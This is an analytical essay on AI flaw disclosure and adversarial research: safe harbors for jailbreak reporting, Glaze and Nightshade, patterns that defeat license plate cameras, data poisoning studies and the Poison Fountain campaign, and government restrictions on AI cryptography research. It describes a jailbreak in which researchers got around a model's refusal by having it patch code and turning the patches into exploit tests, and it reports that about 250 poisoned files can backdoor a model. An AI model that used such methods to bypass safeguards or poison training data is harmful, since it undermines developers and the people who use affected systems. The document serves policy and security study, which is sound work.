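Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a paper by 34 authors that renewed the call for safe harbors. The paper also proposed a standard report form with a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, and statistics on how often it appears. It called for a new Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to every affected company, set a delay before publication, and handle requests for more time.

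Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, so they built an open-source tool that turns one submission into a report for everyone affected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in forms to warn a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. But when the tool launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations, so researchers still had to do most of the work.

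Google has argued that disclosure programs do not suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both could be right, because a company may be able to block a reported method within days without removing the weakness behind it.

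Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the research organization Transluce gives developers advance notice of flaws that are clearly undesirable, that attackers could soon exploit, and that have a feasible technical fix. Most problems with a model's behavior do not meet all these conditions. Excluding them seems sensible, because delaying publication achieves little if no fix is coming. But Transluce says universal jailbreaks can qualify for advance notice, and they do not always have a lasting fix.

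People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts reports on three of them in its vulnerability program. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. The disagreement has legal as well as practical consequences, because a company's promise to protect people who report vulnerabilities doesn't protect someone whose finding the company doesn't consider a vulnerability. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no disclosure channel.

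Even companies that accept jailbreak reports usually grade them privately. Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests models for several leading developers, says the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports against a public standard, coordinate fixes, and pay researchers from a fund the developers finance. An outside grader could also have helped in the dispute over Eurostar's chatbot.

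Anthropic has partly done this for hacking. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement. They may also tell other affected companies, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Its program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government after the Fable 5 episode. That probably explains the timing, but a better reason for the distinction may be that defenders can use the details of a hacking jailbreak, while few members of the public could do anything useful with the details of one for nerve gas.

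### Whether protection would shelter abusers

Owners object that any abuser can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people do. Researchers would have to stay within the systems the company has opened to testing, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. They could not disrupt the service or harm its users. If they came across someone else's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. A ransomware gang would struggle to operate if it had to report its jailbreaks and follow the other rules.

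This answer is nearly complete for lawsuits, because courts can look at what someone did and refuse protection to anyone who broke the conditions. In any case, the scammers in Poipet were unlikely to worry about being sued for breach of contract.

The answer is weaker for account bans. The model may have helped with weeks of attacks before anyone can tell that a supposed researcher has reported nothing. Registration reduces this risk, because the company can still suspend unregistered accounts at once, but an abuser with a university email address and a plausible plan might manage to register. Longpre and colleagues stress that bans also discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that malicious users go on exploiting.

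Klyman and colleagues went further and told Congress that safety testing brings no additional risk, since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This claim was too strong in 2024 and looks worse after Zero Energy, because some abusers who could not find a jailbreak themselves could follow published instructions. By 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave conceded more to the owners. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, check the identity of everyone who uses the clearinghouse, and let researchers describe their work publicly only in general terms, after the flaw is repaired or a set period has passed. These limits would make the results somewhat harder for other scientists to reproduce, but they are reasonable for the most capable models.

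### Who the conditions leave out

The registration scheme favors people backed by institutions. The artist who tested Midjourney might not have qualified, and log4j might not have either. Longpre and colleagues concede that companies could also choose a few friendly partner institutions and exclude more critical ones, which would restore the favoritism the scheme was supposed to remove.

A company's promise also binds only that company. If Larkfield adopted a safe harbor, the city housing office could still sue the student, and a prosecutor could still charge her. Larkfield would only have to make it known that she had acted in good faith. Researchers are least protected when they study image generators that produce sexual images of children, because possessing the evidence can itself be a crime. FLARE-AI screens for such material at the start and directs the person to the authorities instead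 of accepting it. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to provide safe harbors for responsible testing of illegal outputs, since no company can.

The conditions also do not settle how long a researcher should wait for a repair that may never work. A coordination center would take that decision away from the owner, but its staff would still have to decide how long to wait.

A safe harbor based on coordinated disclosure does not help people like Benn Jordan, who want a system to keep failing when someone uses it on them.

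## The case for disruption by people subject to AI systems

People who defend work like Benn Jordan's hold that some disruption is legitimate because the system's owner opposes it. A more careful version of the argument covers only cases where an employer, a landlord or a police force uses an AI system on people who never agreed to it and cannot avoid it. On this version, those people may make the system fail when it is used on them, and researchers may help. The owner's objection carries little weight because they want protection from the owner. Without that limit, the argument would also justify attacking a hospital's scheduling software, since the hospital would oppose that too.

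### How defenses can work against the public

The best-known academic statement of this view is *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Albert and Penney wrote it with the security writer Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a Microsoft employee.

The case for disruption starts with the claim that machine learning makes people more legible to institutions. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for the way states replaced messy local customs, such as those for naming people and holding land, with standard records that a central office could read. Face recognition similarly makes the people in a crowd identifiable. It mostly helps organizations that already have power over those people, who may have no vote on the system and no practical way to opt out. Clearview AI, which built a face search tool from pictures on the public internet, required anyone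 who wanted to opt out to send it an image of their government ID.

Security researchers use the word "attacker" for anyone who interferes with a system's secrecy, accuracy or availability. In 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a program to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues ask who would be doing the deceiving. A face recognition system treats a masked protester and a masked bank robber identically, so a defense against the robber also works against the protester.

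Some attacks that a good defense would prevent can serve the public. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, could show a woman that a face recognition company had used her photograph and help her sue. Altered inputs could let a photographer publish pictures of a protest without exposing everyone in them to automatic identification. If a lender won't explain its credit model, extracting the model may be one of the few ways to learn whether it relies on race or gender. The lawsuit and the credit model are examples of auditing, which a safe harbor for outside testers could cover, but the photographer needs the system to keep failing.

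Albert and colleagues also describe an arms race. Dissidents wear masks, and the state adopts software that reconstructs covered faces. They switch to patterned clothing, and the state hardens its system with a published toolkit. They print special eyeglasses, and the state gives up on face recognition and identifies people by their irises or their walk. Albert and colleagues use this story to warn researchers who publish defenses. But it could be used equally well to argue against the dissidents' tactics, because each success pushes the state toward more invasive methods.

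Neither side probably deserves much of the blame, because owners have other reasons to collect more data. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a 2024 Flock presentation that advertised a "Vehicle Fingerprint", which lets police search by decals, bumper stickers and racks when they lack a full plate number. Witnesses often remember only part of a plate, so Flock likely had reason to build the feature even without adversarial patterns. The feature also limits what a plate pattern can achieve, because police can still search for the car's racks and stickers, and an odd-looking decal gives them another detail to search by.

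The 2020 paper ends with recommendations for vendors, drawn from efforts to restrain the commercial spyware industry, rather than a demand for a right to disrupt. Vendors should refuse customers with poor human rights records, decline to harden systems against protesters, and build in attack logs and automatic shut-offs for misuse. The authors admit that voluntary rules have done little to stop spyware abuse. Logging attacks could also backfire, since an abusive government could use the logs to identify people who tried to evade its cameras.

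### Why few researchers build such tools

A year later, Kendra Albert and Siva Kumar, with two other colleagues, asked why their field so rarely treats the AI system itself as the adversary. For *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), they went through the 1,918 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2020, and picked out 91 about interfering with models or preventing interference. The conference had required a statement of each paper's broader impact, and 88 of the 91 had one.

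Of those 88 statements, 62 treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Another 11 did not, and the coders could not classify the rest. Attackers were treated as bad and defenders as good in 38 statements, while 8 disagreed with this view and 42 took no position. The authors conclude that most of these researchers hold both assumptions. The counts support this for the first assumption but not for the second, which fewer than half of the statements expressed.

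The statements are also weak evidence of researchers' values. Two thirds of them mainly restated the paper's conclusions, as busy people tend to do when a statement is compulsory. The study also does not establish that values explain the shortage of tools for protesters. Funding might explain it, since the military helped fund 32 of the 91 papers and industry helped fund 28. Some researchers may not want to spend two years on a tool that won't work against the next model.

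### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists have had more help than protesters. An image generator can learn to imitate an illustrator from a fairly small number of pictures, and a group led by Ben Zhao at the University of Chicago built two tools in response. Glaze, released in 2023, makes barely noticeable changes to a picture that shift how a model represents its style. A model trained on treated charcoal portraits might learn a style closer to abstract painting. Nightshade, released in 2024, changes how a model represents a picture's subject. After training on enough treated pictures of dogs, a model prompted for a dog may produce a cat.

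Glaze protects the artist who uses it, and other users of the model lose only the ability to generate good imitations of that artist. Nightshade makes the model worse for other users too, such as anyone who asks for a picture of a dog. Its developers say they want to make unlicensed training data expensive enough that companies will pay artists for licenses, and that they do not aim to break models.

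Both tools did well in their developers' own tests. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of the tool with more than 1,000 artists, and reports that the tool disrupted imitation over 92% of the time under normal conditions and over 85% against countermeasures. The Nightshade team found that fewer than 100 treated images could corrupt a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading open image generator.

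Other researchers have since broken both Glaze and Nightshade. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple, widely available image processing could badly weaken Glaze and similar tools. *LightShed* (Foerster and colleagues, 2025) detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could then remove much of their effect.

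Better versions of the tools can't fully solve this problem. An artist posts a picture once, with whatever protection exists that day, but a company can keep its copy until someone finds a way around the protection. The Chicago group itself warns that Glaze is not a permanent solution. Glaze may still be worth using on pictures an artist was going to post anyway, because not everyone who copies them will bother to remove the protection. But an artist who posts new work only because Glaze seems to make it safe could end up worse off.

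Research that breaks Glaze is also disruption research. A university lab owns the system, and artists lose protection when it is broken. It is hard to argue that outsiders should be free to publish weaknesses in ChatGPT but not in Glaze. Artists are better off knowing about these weaknesses, even though the same papers help people who want to copy their work.

AI companies have said little about these tools in public. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked them about Nightshade in October 2023. Ars Technica later asked OpenAI about a different kind of tool, which traps web crawlers, the programs that gather training data, in endless junk pages. OpenAI replied in January 2025 that it was aware of efforts to disrupt crawlers and designed its systems to withstand them, an answer that would also apply to Nightshade. Ignoring a tool takes less effort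 than fighting it if a company can filter its data.

### Confusing license plate cameras

Drivers have less choice than artists, who can keep a picture offline. Flock's cameras record passing vehicles in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026, police in Florida arrested one of their own officers, who had used Flock to look up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times without authorization. According to EFF, a Texas sheriff's office searched data from more than 83,000 plate readers for a woman suspected of managing her own abortion.

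Plate readers also make mistakes. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of stolen-car alerts were false alarms, and a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read only 29% of plates correctly. Jordan points to a family whom police held at gunpoint after a plate reader error. The Decoder reports that the family received $1.9 million, paid by taxpayers.

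Jordan's plate patterns exploit the difference between how people and software read an image. Carscoops notes that a plate with his decal stays legible even in the camera's picture. Another researcher, Harari, offers a 3D-printed cover with a pattern made for each owner's plate, and calls untraceable, unaccountable tracking "fundamentally immoral". According to Blaze News, he told readers he had not tried it on a real Flock camera.

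Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, runs a project called noRecognition. It trains a model to paint patterns, tests each one against detection software, and adjusts the ones that fail to fool it. He reports that after about 31 million tests, the project could defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he had chosen. In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, he and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said afterwards, according to TechSpot.

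That is promising but weak evidence. Swearingen was judging his own product, and he is raising money to sell shirts and hoodies with the patterns. One car passing one camera also doesn't show whether the patterns work at night or after Flock updates its software. He is keeping his strongest patterns secret so that camera companies can't quickly develop defenses. An AI company that withholds a jailbreak from the public gives much the same reason in reverse, since it wants to keep attackers from using it. In both cases outsiders have to take someone's word for the results.

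Flock's known reactions have focused more on its critics and on research into its devices than on the patterns. On December 8, 2025, its chief executive, Garrett Langley, emailed the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, that Flock and its police customers were "under coordinated attack". The email, quoted in Cville Country's *Flock CEO includes Charlottesville, Staunton in email blaming activists*, also complained about activists. The chief, Jim Williams, answered that residents were raising concerns about surveillance and that this was "democracy in action", according to Have I Been Flocked, a site run by critics of the company. Staunton then canceled its contract and announced that it would remove its six readers.

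Jordan thought the email had probably gone to many police departments, because it came from a no-reply address. He told Straight Arrow News that police had already come to his house once after he filmed Flock cameras, and he called the email reckless. Jordan is the only source for that visit. But he is right about the risk, because police can arrest the critics a company describes to them as attackers.

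Flock has also been harsh about device research. Its security chief dismissed online claims that the company had been hacked as "false and/or misleading", and pointed to a test that Flock had hired an outside firm, Bishop Fox, to run. Van Pelt's *Trust Me, Bro* quotes the same post accusing someone who had reported flaws of getting a device by "illegal, unauthorized means". If the device was stolen, Flock can fairly complain about the theft, but the flaws are still real. The company does sometimes back down. After a spokesperson wrongly told a Texas newspaper that the testing firm IPVM examined plate readers in an indoor lab, Flock wrote to the paper to correct this.

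### Florida's license plate law

Florida's 2025 statute is the clearest example of a law that applies to this research. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025), the state already banned coverings that interfere with recording a license plate, but treated them as a traffic infraction with a base fine of $60. The new law made the violation a crime and added offenses for devices.

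| Act | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Knowingly altering a plate or covering it so that people or cameras can't read it | 60 days in jail, $500 fine |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | 60 days in jail, $500 fine |
| Making, selling or distributing one | 1 year in jail, $1,000 fine |
| Using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it | 5 years in prison, $5,000 fine |

The definition in the Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) covers any device made or modified to go on a vehicle so that cameras can't record the plate's main features. A printed copy of Jordan's decal fits that definition well, even if the researcher never puts it on a car. A researcher who only runs pictures of plates through software has probably not made a device. So the law mostly blocks the step from simulation to a real car, which is the step the existing research most needs.

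The repair-rights advocate Louis Rossmann argues that Florida has in effect criminalized tools that challenge surveillance, even when a person can still read the license plate. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) similarly describes the law as guaranteeing companies like Flock a clear view.

Bankson, the bill's sponsor, writes in *Legislature fixes license plate obscuring law* that the Seminole County Sheriff's Office brought him the bill because of "tag flipping", in which drivers hide or swap plates to avoid tickets. He cites a 150% rise in obscured plates from 2022 to 2023. He has an interest in making his law look sensible, but the text supports his account because it begins with devices that switch or flip plates. On this evidence, the law restricts research because it was carelessly drafted, and calling it suppression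 goes too far.

The law's drafting first caused trouble for ordinary drivers, because police took it to cover decorative frames. The Miami Herald cites a local television report of about 1,000 tickets and one wrongful arrest. In 2026 legislators passed a correction, due to take effect on October 1, according to ClickOrlando's *New Florida license plate law takes effect this year* (2026). The Florida Legislature's *SB 488* (2026) allows frames that leave the plate number and registration sticker visible, but keeps the ban on devices that interfere with recording and adds no exception for research. An exception for tests on private land would have hindered the police very little. Drivers with football-team frames, who far outnumber adversarial machine learning researchers, had complained to their representatives.

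### Where research ends

The political argument defends both research and the use of its results, so it is easy to lose track of which one an owner is restricting. Data poisoning shows the difference. Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, describes a joint study published in October 2025 by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers wanted to know how much poisoned data a model can tolerate, and found that as few as 250 malicious files among the millions in its training data could secretly poison it.

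A few months later, people working in the AI industry launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website operators to add links that feed poisoned data to AI companies' crawlers. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that Anthropic's study inspired the campaign, and that the person who described it works for a major US technology company and asked for anonymity. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) adds that the organizers want to draw attention to how vulnerable AI systems are.

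Poison Fountain uses a research finding, but it is a call to action. It has no test model and no limit on the damage, and its purpose is to make working systems worse. An AI company that blocks its links is not suppressing research, whatever one thinks of the cause. Whether taking part breaks computer-misuse law is a separate question. Trying to stop the original study because activists might read it would be an attempt to suppress research. Owners can fairly point out that activists did read it, but developers also needed to know that 250 files might be enough to poison a model.

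The same distinction between research and other activity applies to the protests against Flock. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a man who blocks a camera by holding up a sign on a rake, and others who damage cameras. Neither activity is research. Swearingen's project is harder to classify because it combines research (testing a pattern on a car) with selling hoodies.

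### Who decides which systems deserve disruption

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), a survey of beneficial attacks, defines its subject as work with a legitimate human rights or humanitarian purpose that does not introduce "new kinds of societal harm". This standard is sensible, but someone has to judge which attacks meet it, and almost everyone who attacks a system thinks the attack is justified. Flock's customers could also claim a humanitarian purpose for the cameras.

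Letting voters decide whether to use an AI system can work in a democracy, as Staunton shows, and where it does, people have less reason to disrupt the system themselves. But a town can only vote on its own cameras. Staunton's residents could not have stopped a sheriff in another state from searching tens of thousands of cameras elsewhere, and a driver passing through a town has no vote there. The dissidents in the 2020 paper live under a government that would never give them a say.

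The question matters less when a tool affects only the person who uses it. Someone who wears a patterned shirt to stop software from tracking them decides only for themselves, like someone who draws the curtains. Glaze is similar. A person who poisons a shared model decides for millions of users without consulting them, and needs a much better justification than dislike of the company. Nightshade falls between the two. It harms only models whose developers train on the treated pictures, but the users of those models did not choose the data.

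### Bystanders and criminals

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that data poisoning could harm bystanders. Large AI companies filter their data, so a campaign against ChatGPT may have little effect on it. Hospitals and banks often use narrower datasets with fewer checks, so poisoned data meant for someone else could do more harm there. A medical assistant, for example, might give good advice on everything except one condition. Nightshade's developers can fairly reply that a company can avoid the harm by licensing its pictures, but that doesn't help patients.

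Self-protection can also hurt bystanders. If tenants learned of the flaw in Larkfield's rental software and reworded their cover letters to get past it, many people would sympathize. But any apartment a tenant got this way would be lost to another applicant, who might be poorer. Jordan's plate patterns make software either miss a plate or misread it. A missed plate leaves a gap in the records, but a misread one could put another driver's number there, and police have already held an innocent family at gunpoint because of a plate reader's mistake. Anyone designing such patterns should try to make the software miss plates, and should test whether it misreads them instead.

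Criminals will use these tools too. Albert and colleagues accept this when they compare the protester to the bank robber, and they offer no way to help only the protester. They instead put the duty on vendors and their customers, who can choose whom to sell a system to and where to use it. This is a reasonable way to limit surveillance, but it does little to help someone whose stolen car is disguised by a patterned wrap.

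The patterns obstruct mass tracking more than they obstruct an investigation. Swearingen's patterns do not stop the camera from recording, so detectives who know when and where a robbery happened can still watch the footage, though there may be none if the camera stores only the vehicles its software detects. A witness can still read a plate with Jordan's decal on it. Police lose the ability to search everyone's movements in seconds and the instant alert when a stolen car goes by. But a thief who wants to hide a plate can already replace it with a stolen one. The patterns therefore probably help criminals less than they help everyone else, though this would change if they became cheap and reliable enough to use on every getaway car.

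## Governments' reasons for restricting the research, and for needing it

Like any owner of an AI system, a police force that uses license plate readers wants them to be hard to fool. But governments also have two interests that private owners lack. They are responsible for national security, so they worry about what an enemy could do with a published attack. They may also one day have to stop an AI system that its owner can't or won't shut down, which would require people who know how to make AI systems fail. These interests can conflict over a single finding. Suppose someone discovers an input that makes a widely used model freeze. An army that relies on the model wants the flaw repaired quietly, while an intelligence agency might like to use it against a rival's copy. Officials planning for an emergency would prefer that the flaw remain usable.

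### The security case for secrecy

Some findings help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while, and nobody can take back a publication. OpenAI could reverse its mistaken ban of log4j after 11 days, but a government that let someone publish a reliable way to blind a missile-warning system couldn't undo the disclosure. Officials may also know things about an adversary that they can't tell the researcher, so even an honest official may have to refuse permission without giving the real reason.

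The value of secrecy depends on how long a repair takes and how soon adversaries would find the flaw anyway. Suppose a repair takes 12 months and a hostile intelligence service would need 8 months to find the flaw. Immediate publication exposes users for 12 months, while secrecy during the repair reduces that to 4. But if secrecy shuts out people who would have helped, and the repair takes 24 months as a result, users are exposed for 16 months to an attack that nobody has warned them about. In this example, secrecy lengthens the exposure if it makes the repair take more than 20 months.

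The example understates the risk of publication. It treats a month of exposure to one intelligence service as equal to a month of exposure to every criminal with an internet connection, though the second is usually much worse. It also assumes that a repair will eventually work, which is often untrue of AI models.

### Cryptography research from 1977 to 1981

The US government has tried before to restrict academic research into a security technology: cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes. Cryptography has little to do with disrupting AI, but the case shows how officials responded when outsiders entered a field the state had dominated.

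Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had few rivals in the United States. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT developed public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, received a letter warning that people presenting papers on encryption might break arms-export rules. The writer turned out to work at the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed, as the blogger Rachelandthecity recounts in *Thomas Massie Fought the NSA* (2026).

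The letter had no legal force, but it frightened people. MIT had promised to mail a paper on the new RSA cipher to anyone who asked, but it delayed sending the copies. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers for them, because a university lawyer thought a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case.

In 1978 the government went further and issued secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and another to a group in Seattle that had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

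The NSA also asked Congress for power over publication but did not get it, and its director, Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Inman, who had by then moved to the CIA, warned scientists in the early 1980s that the government might impose restrictions if they did not restrain themselves, according to Rachelandthecity. Some researchers submitted papers, but the practice faded and open research kept growing.

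The scientists turned out to be right. Public-key cryptography came to protect online banking, shopping and private messages, and delaying it would have left everyone less secure. But people who oppose restrictions on AI research should be careful with this precedent, because much of what alarmed the NSA in 1977 was stronger encryption, whereas AI disruption research studies how to attack systems.

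Published codebreaking is a closer parallel. In 1982 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir broke an early public-key system that Hellman had designed with Ralph Merkle. Hardly anyone depended on it yet, so publishing the attack did little harm and steered people toward stronger systems. Publishing the same attack on a cipher that every bank used would have done far more harm. In deciding whether to keep research secret, the number of people who already rely on the broken system may matter more than whether the research is offensive or defensive.

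### The NSA's request to AI companies

The same consideration explains much of what happened in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could not have been better, because the internet was in the middle of moving to new ciphers and there was still time to learn which ones to trust.

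Then the models found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately discovered them while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government, which on December 2 had urged everyone to move to those standards faster.

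By then the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Faisal adds that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

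It is unclear how far the companies complied. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked for a pause but that some companies may not have agreed. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Google had nearly stopped such research in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no pause and defended this kind of testing as best practice. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

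Some of this disagreement may be about wording, since an agency can call something coordination that a company takes as an instruction. But researchers can't find out what the rules are.

The NSA may soon want formal rules for AI-powered cryptography research. Two people familiar with the matter described the restrictions under consideration as sweeping, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) reports that they could include requiring security clearances for researchers and letting the NSA see significant findings first. The agency might also limit what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses in ciphers.

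Requiring security clearances would probably change the field more than a pause would. With few exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreigners. People with access to the most sensitive secrets usually agree to lifelong government review of what they publish on related subjects. Researchers could not ignore this review as they could the 1981 system. The clearance rules would also restrict research deliberately, while Florida's license plate law seems to have done so by accident.

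Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings. But her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) opposes slowing the discoveries themselves, because no one can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues much the same in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), and adds that limits on researchers could leave the government itself more vulnerable. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts also told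 the government that controls would damage national security.

Goldwasser's distinction between discovery and disclosure is the right place to start, but it does not fully answer the NSA's concern. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. Once a model has worked out an attack, the attack is on a company's servers, where a thief could take it even if no one publishes it. That risk is a good reason to guard the servers better, which the two companies say they have done, but a weaker reason to halt the research, because defenders would then not learn what else is broken.

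The NSA has its own interest in seeing new attacks first, because it breaks codes and could use the attacks before anyone fixed the weaknesses. But so far it has urged the whole country to stop using the affected ciphers, which an agency that wanted to hoard a weakness would be unlikely to do. On this evidence, the request looks more like a justified restriction than suppression, at least for now.

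The pause has no end date, and no one outside the government reviews it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new ciphers in the first half of 2027. A pause tied to such a milestone would be much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

The NSA also has far more influence over these companies than it had over professors in 1977. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next product will find it hard to decline a voluntary request.

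### The June 2026 jailbreak report

The government's reaction to Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 bears more directly on AI disruption research. Katie Moussouris described the test behind the jailbreak in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Amazon's researchers gave Anthropic's models code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to patch it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the patches into scripts that tested whether the patches worked.

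People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was worried about "proofs of concept", small programs that show that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these programs, but security teams also write them routinely, because it is hard to know whether a patch works without trying the attack it is supposed to block.

The export-control order reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. It covered Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Willison, who had a script checking his access to Fable 5, lost it a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

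Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her, also thought that Fable 5 had worked as intended. She argued that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at fixing bugs.

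Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. He told Axios that the government had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models. The outside researcher whom the administration described as a "radical Democrat" had helped the Defense Department create its bug bounty program and had served on several government advisory boards.

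It was never very clear what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. One option was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, which no company knows how to do. An Axios article that Willison quotes cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who suggested that a better attitude might be enough instead. Anthropic restored access on July 1. In the meantime, the government had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first preemptive request of its kind to an American AI company.

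The government's own testers also had trouble that month. According to an official cited by Defense One (2026), the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority to do so came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders.

A short suspension may have been defensible. A serious company had warned officials about a model with real hacking abilities, and the officials couldn't have known on a Friday afternoon how bad the jailbreak was. A nineteen-day suspension is harder to justify, because specialists considered the flaw minor. The politics of a security researcher also have no bearing on how dangerous a jailbreak is.

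### What the episode teaches researchers

The order restricted a product, and nobody punished Amazon for its research, but researchers still have reason to change how they report flaws. "Jailbreak" can mean getting a model to write offensive verse or getting its help with a nerve agent, and officials without technical training may assume the more dangerous kind. A researcher can reduce this risk by stating what the flaw lets someone do that other public models don't already allow. The comparison with GPT-5.5 would have been much more useful in the original report. Anthropic made it after the order, when it looked like an excuse.

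A researcher who finds an ordinary jailbreak should tell the developer first, because the developer can reproduce the problem and perhaps limit it within days. A government may act on the report before anyone has checked it, and the researcher can't control what it does. Some flaws are serious enough that the government should hear of them at once, particularly if the developer ignores the researcher, as xAI apparently ignored Barton-Cooper.

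Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from seeing the models withdrawn, but a competitor would have a great deal to gain. If one phone call about a jailbreak can take a rival's best product off the market for weeks, companies will suspect the motives of everyone who reports one, including graduate students. Specialists who might have told the government that a finding was minor now know that officials may respond by discussing the specialists' politics.

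An expert body that sorted the reports would help with most of this. The administration planned one, called Gold Eagle, but by August had reduced it to a service that sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to an existing platform. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes concerns that the platform could become a target because it would hold so many undisclosed flaws. Senator Mark Warner has proposed replacing the current voluntary access to new models with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties.

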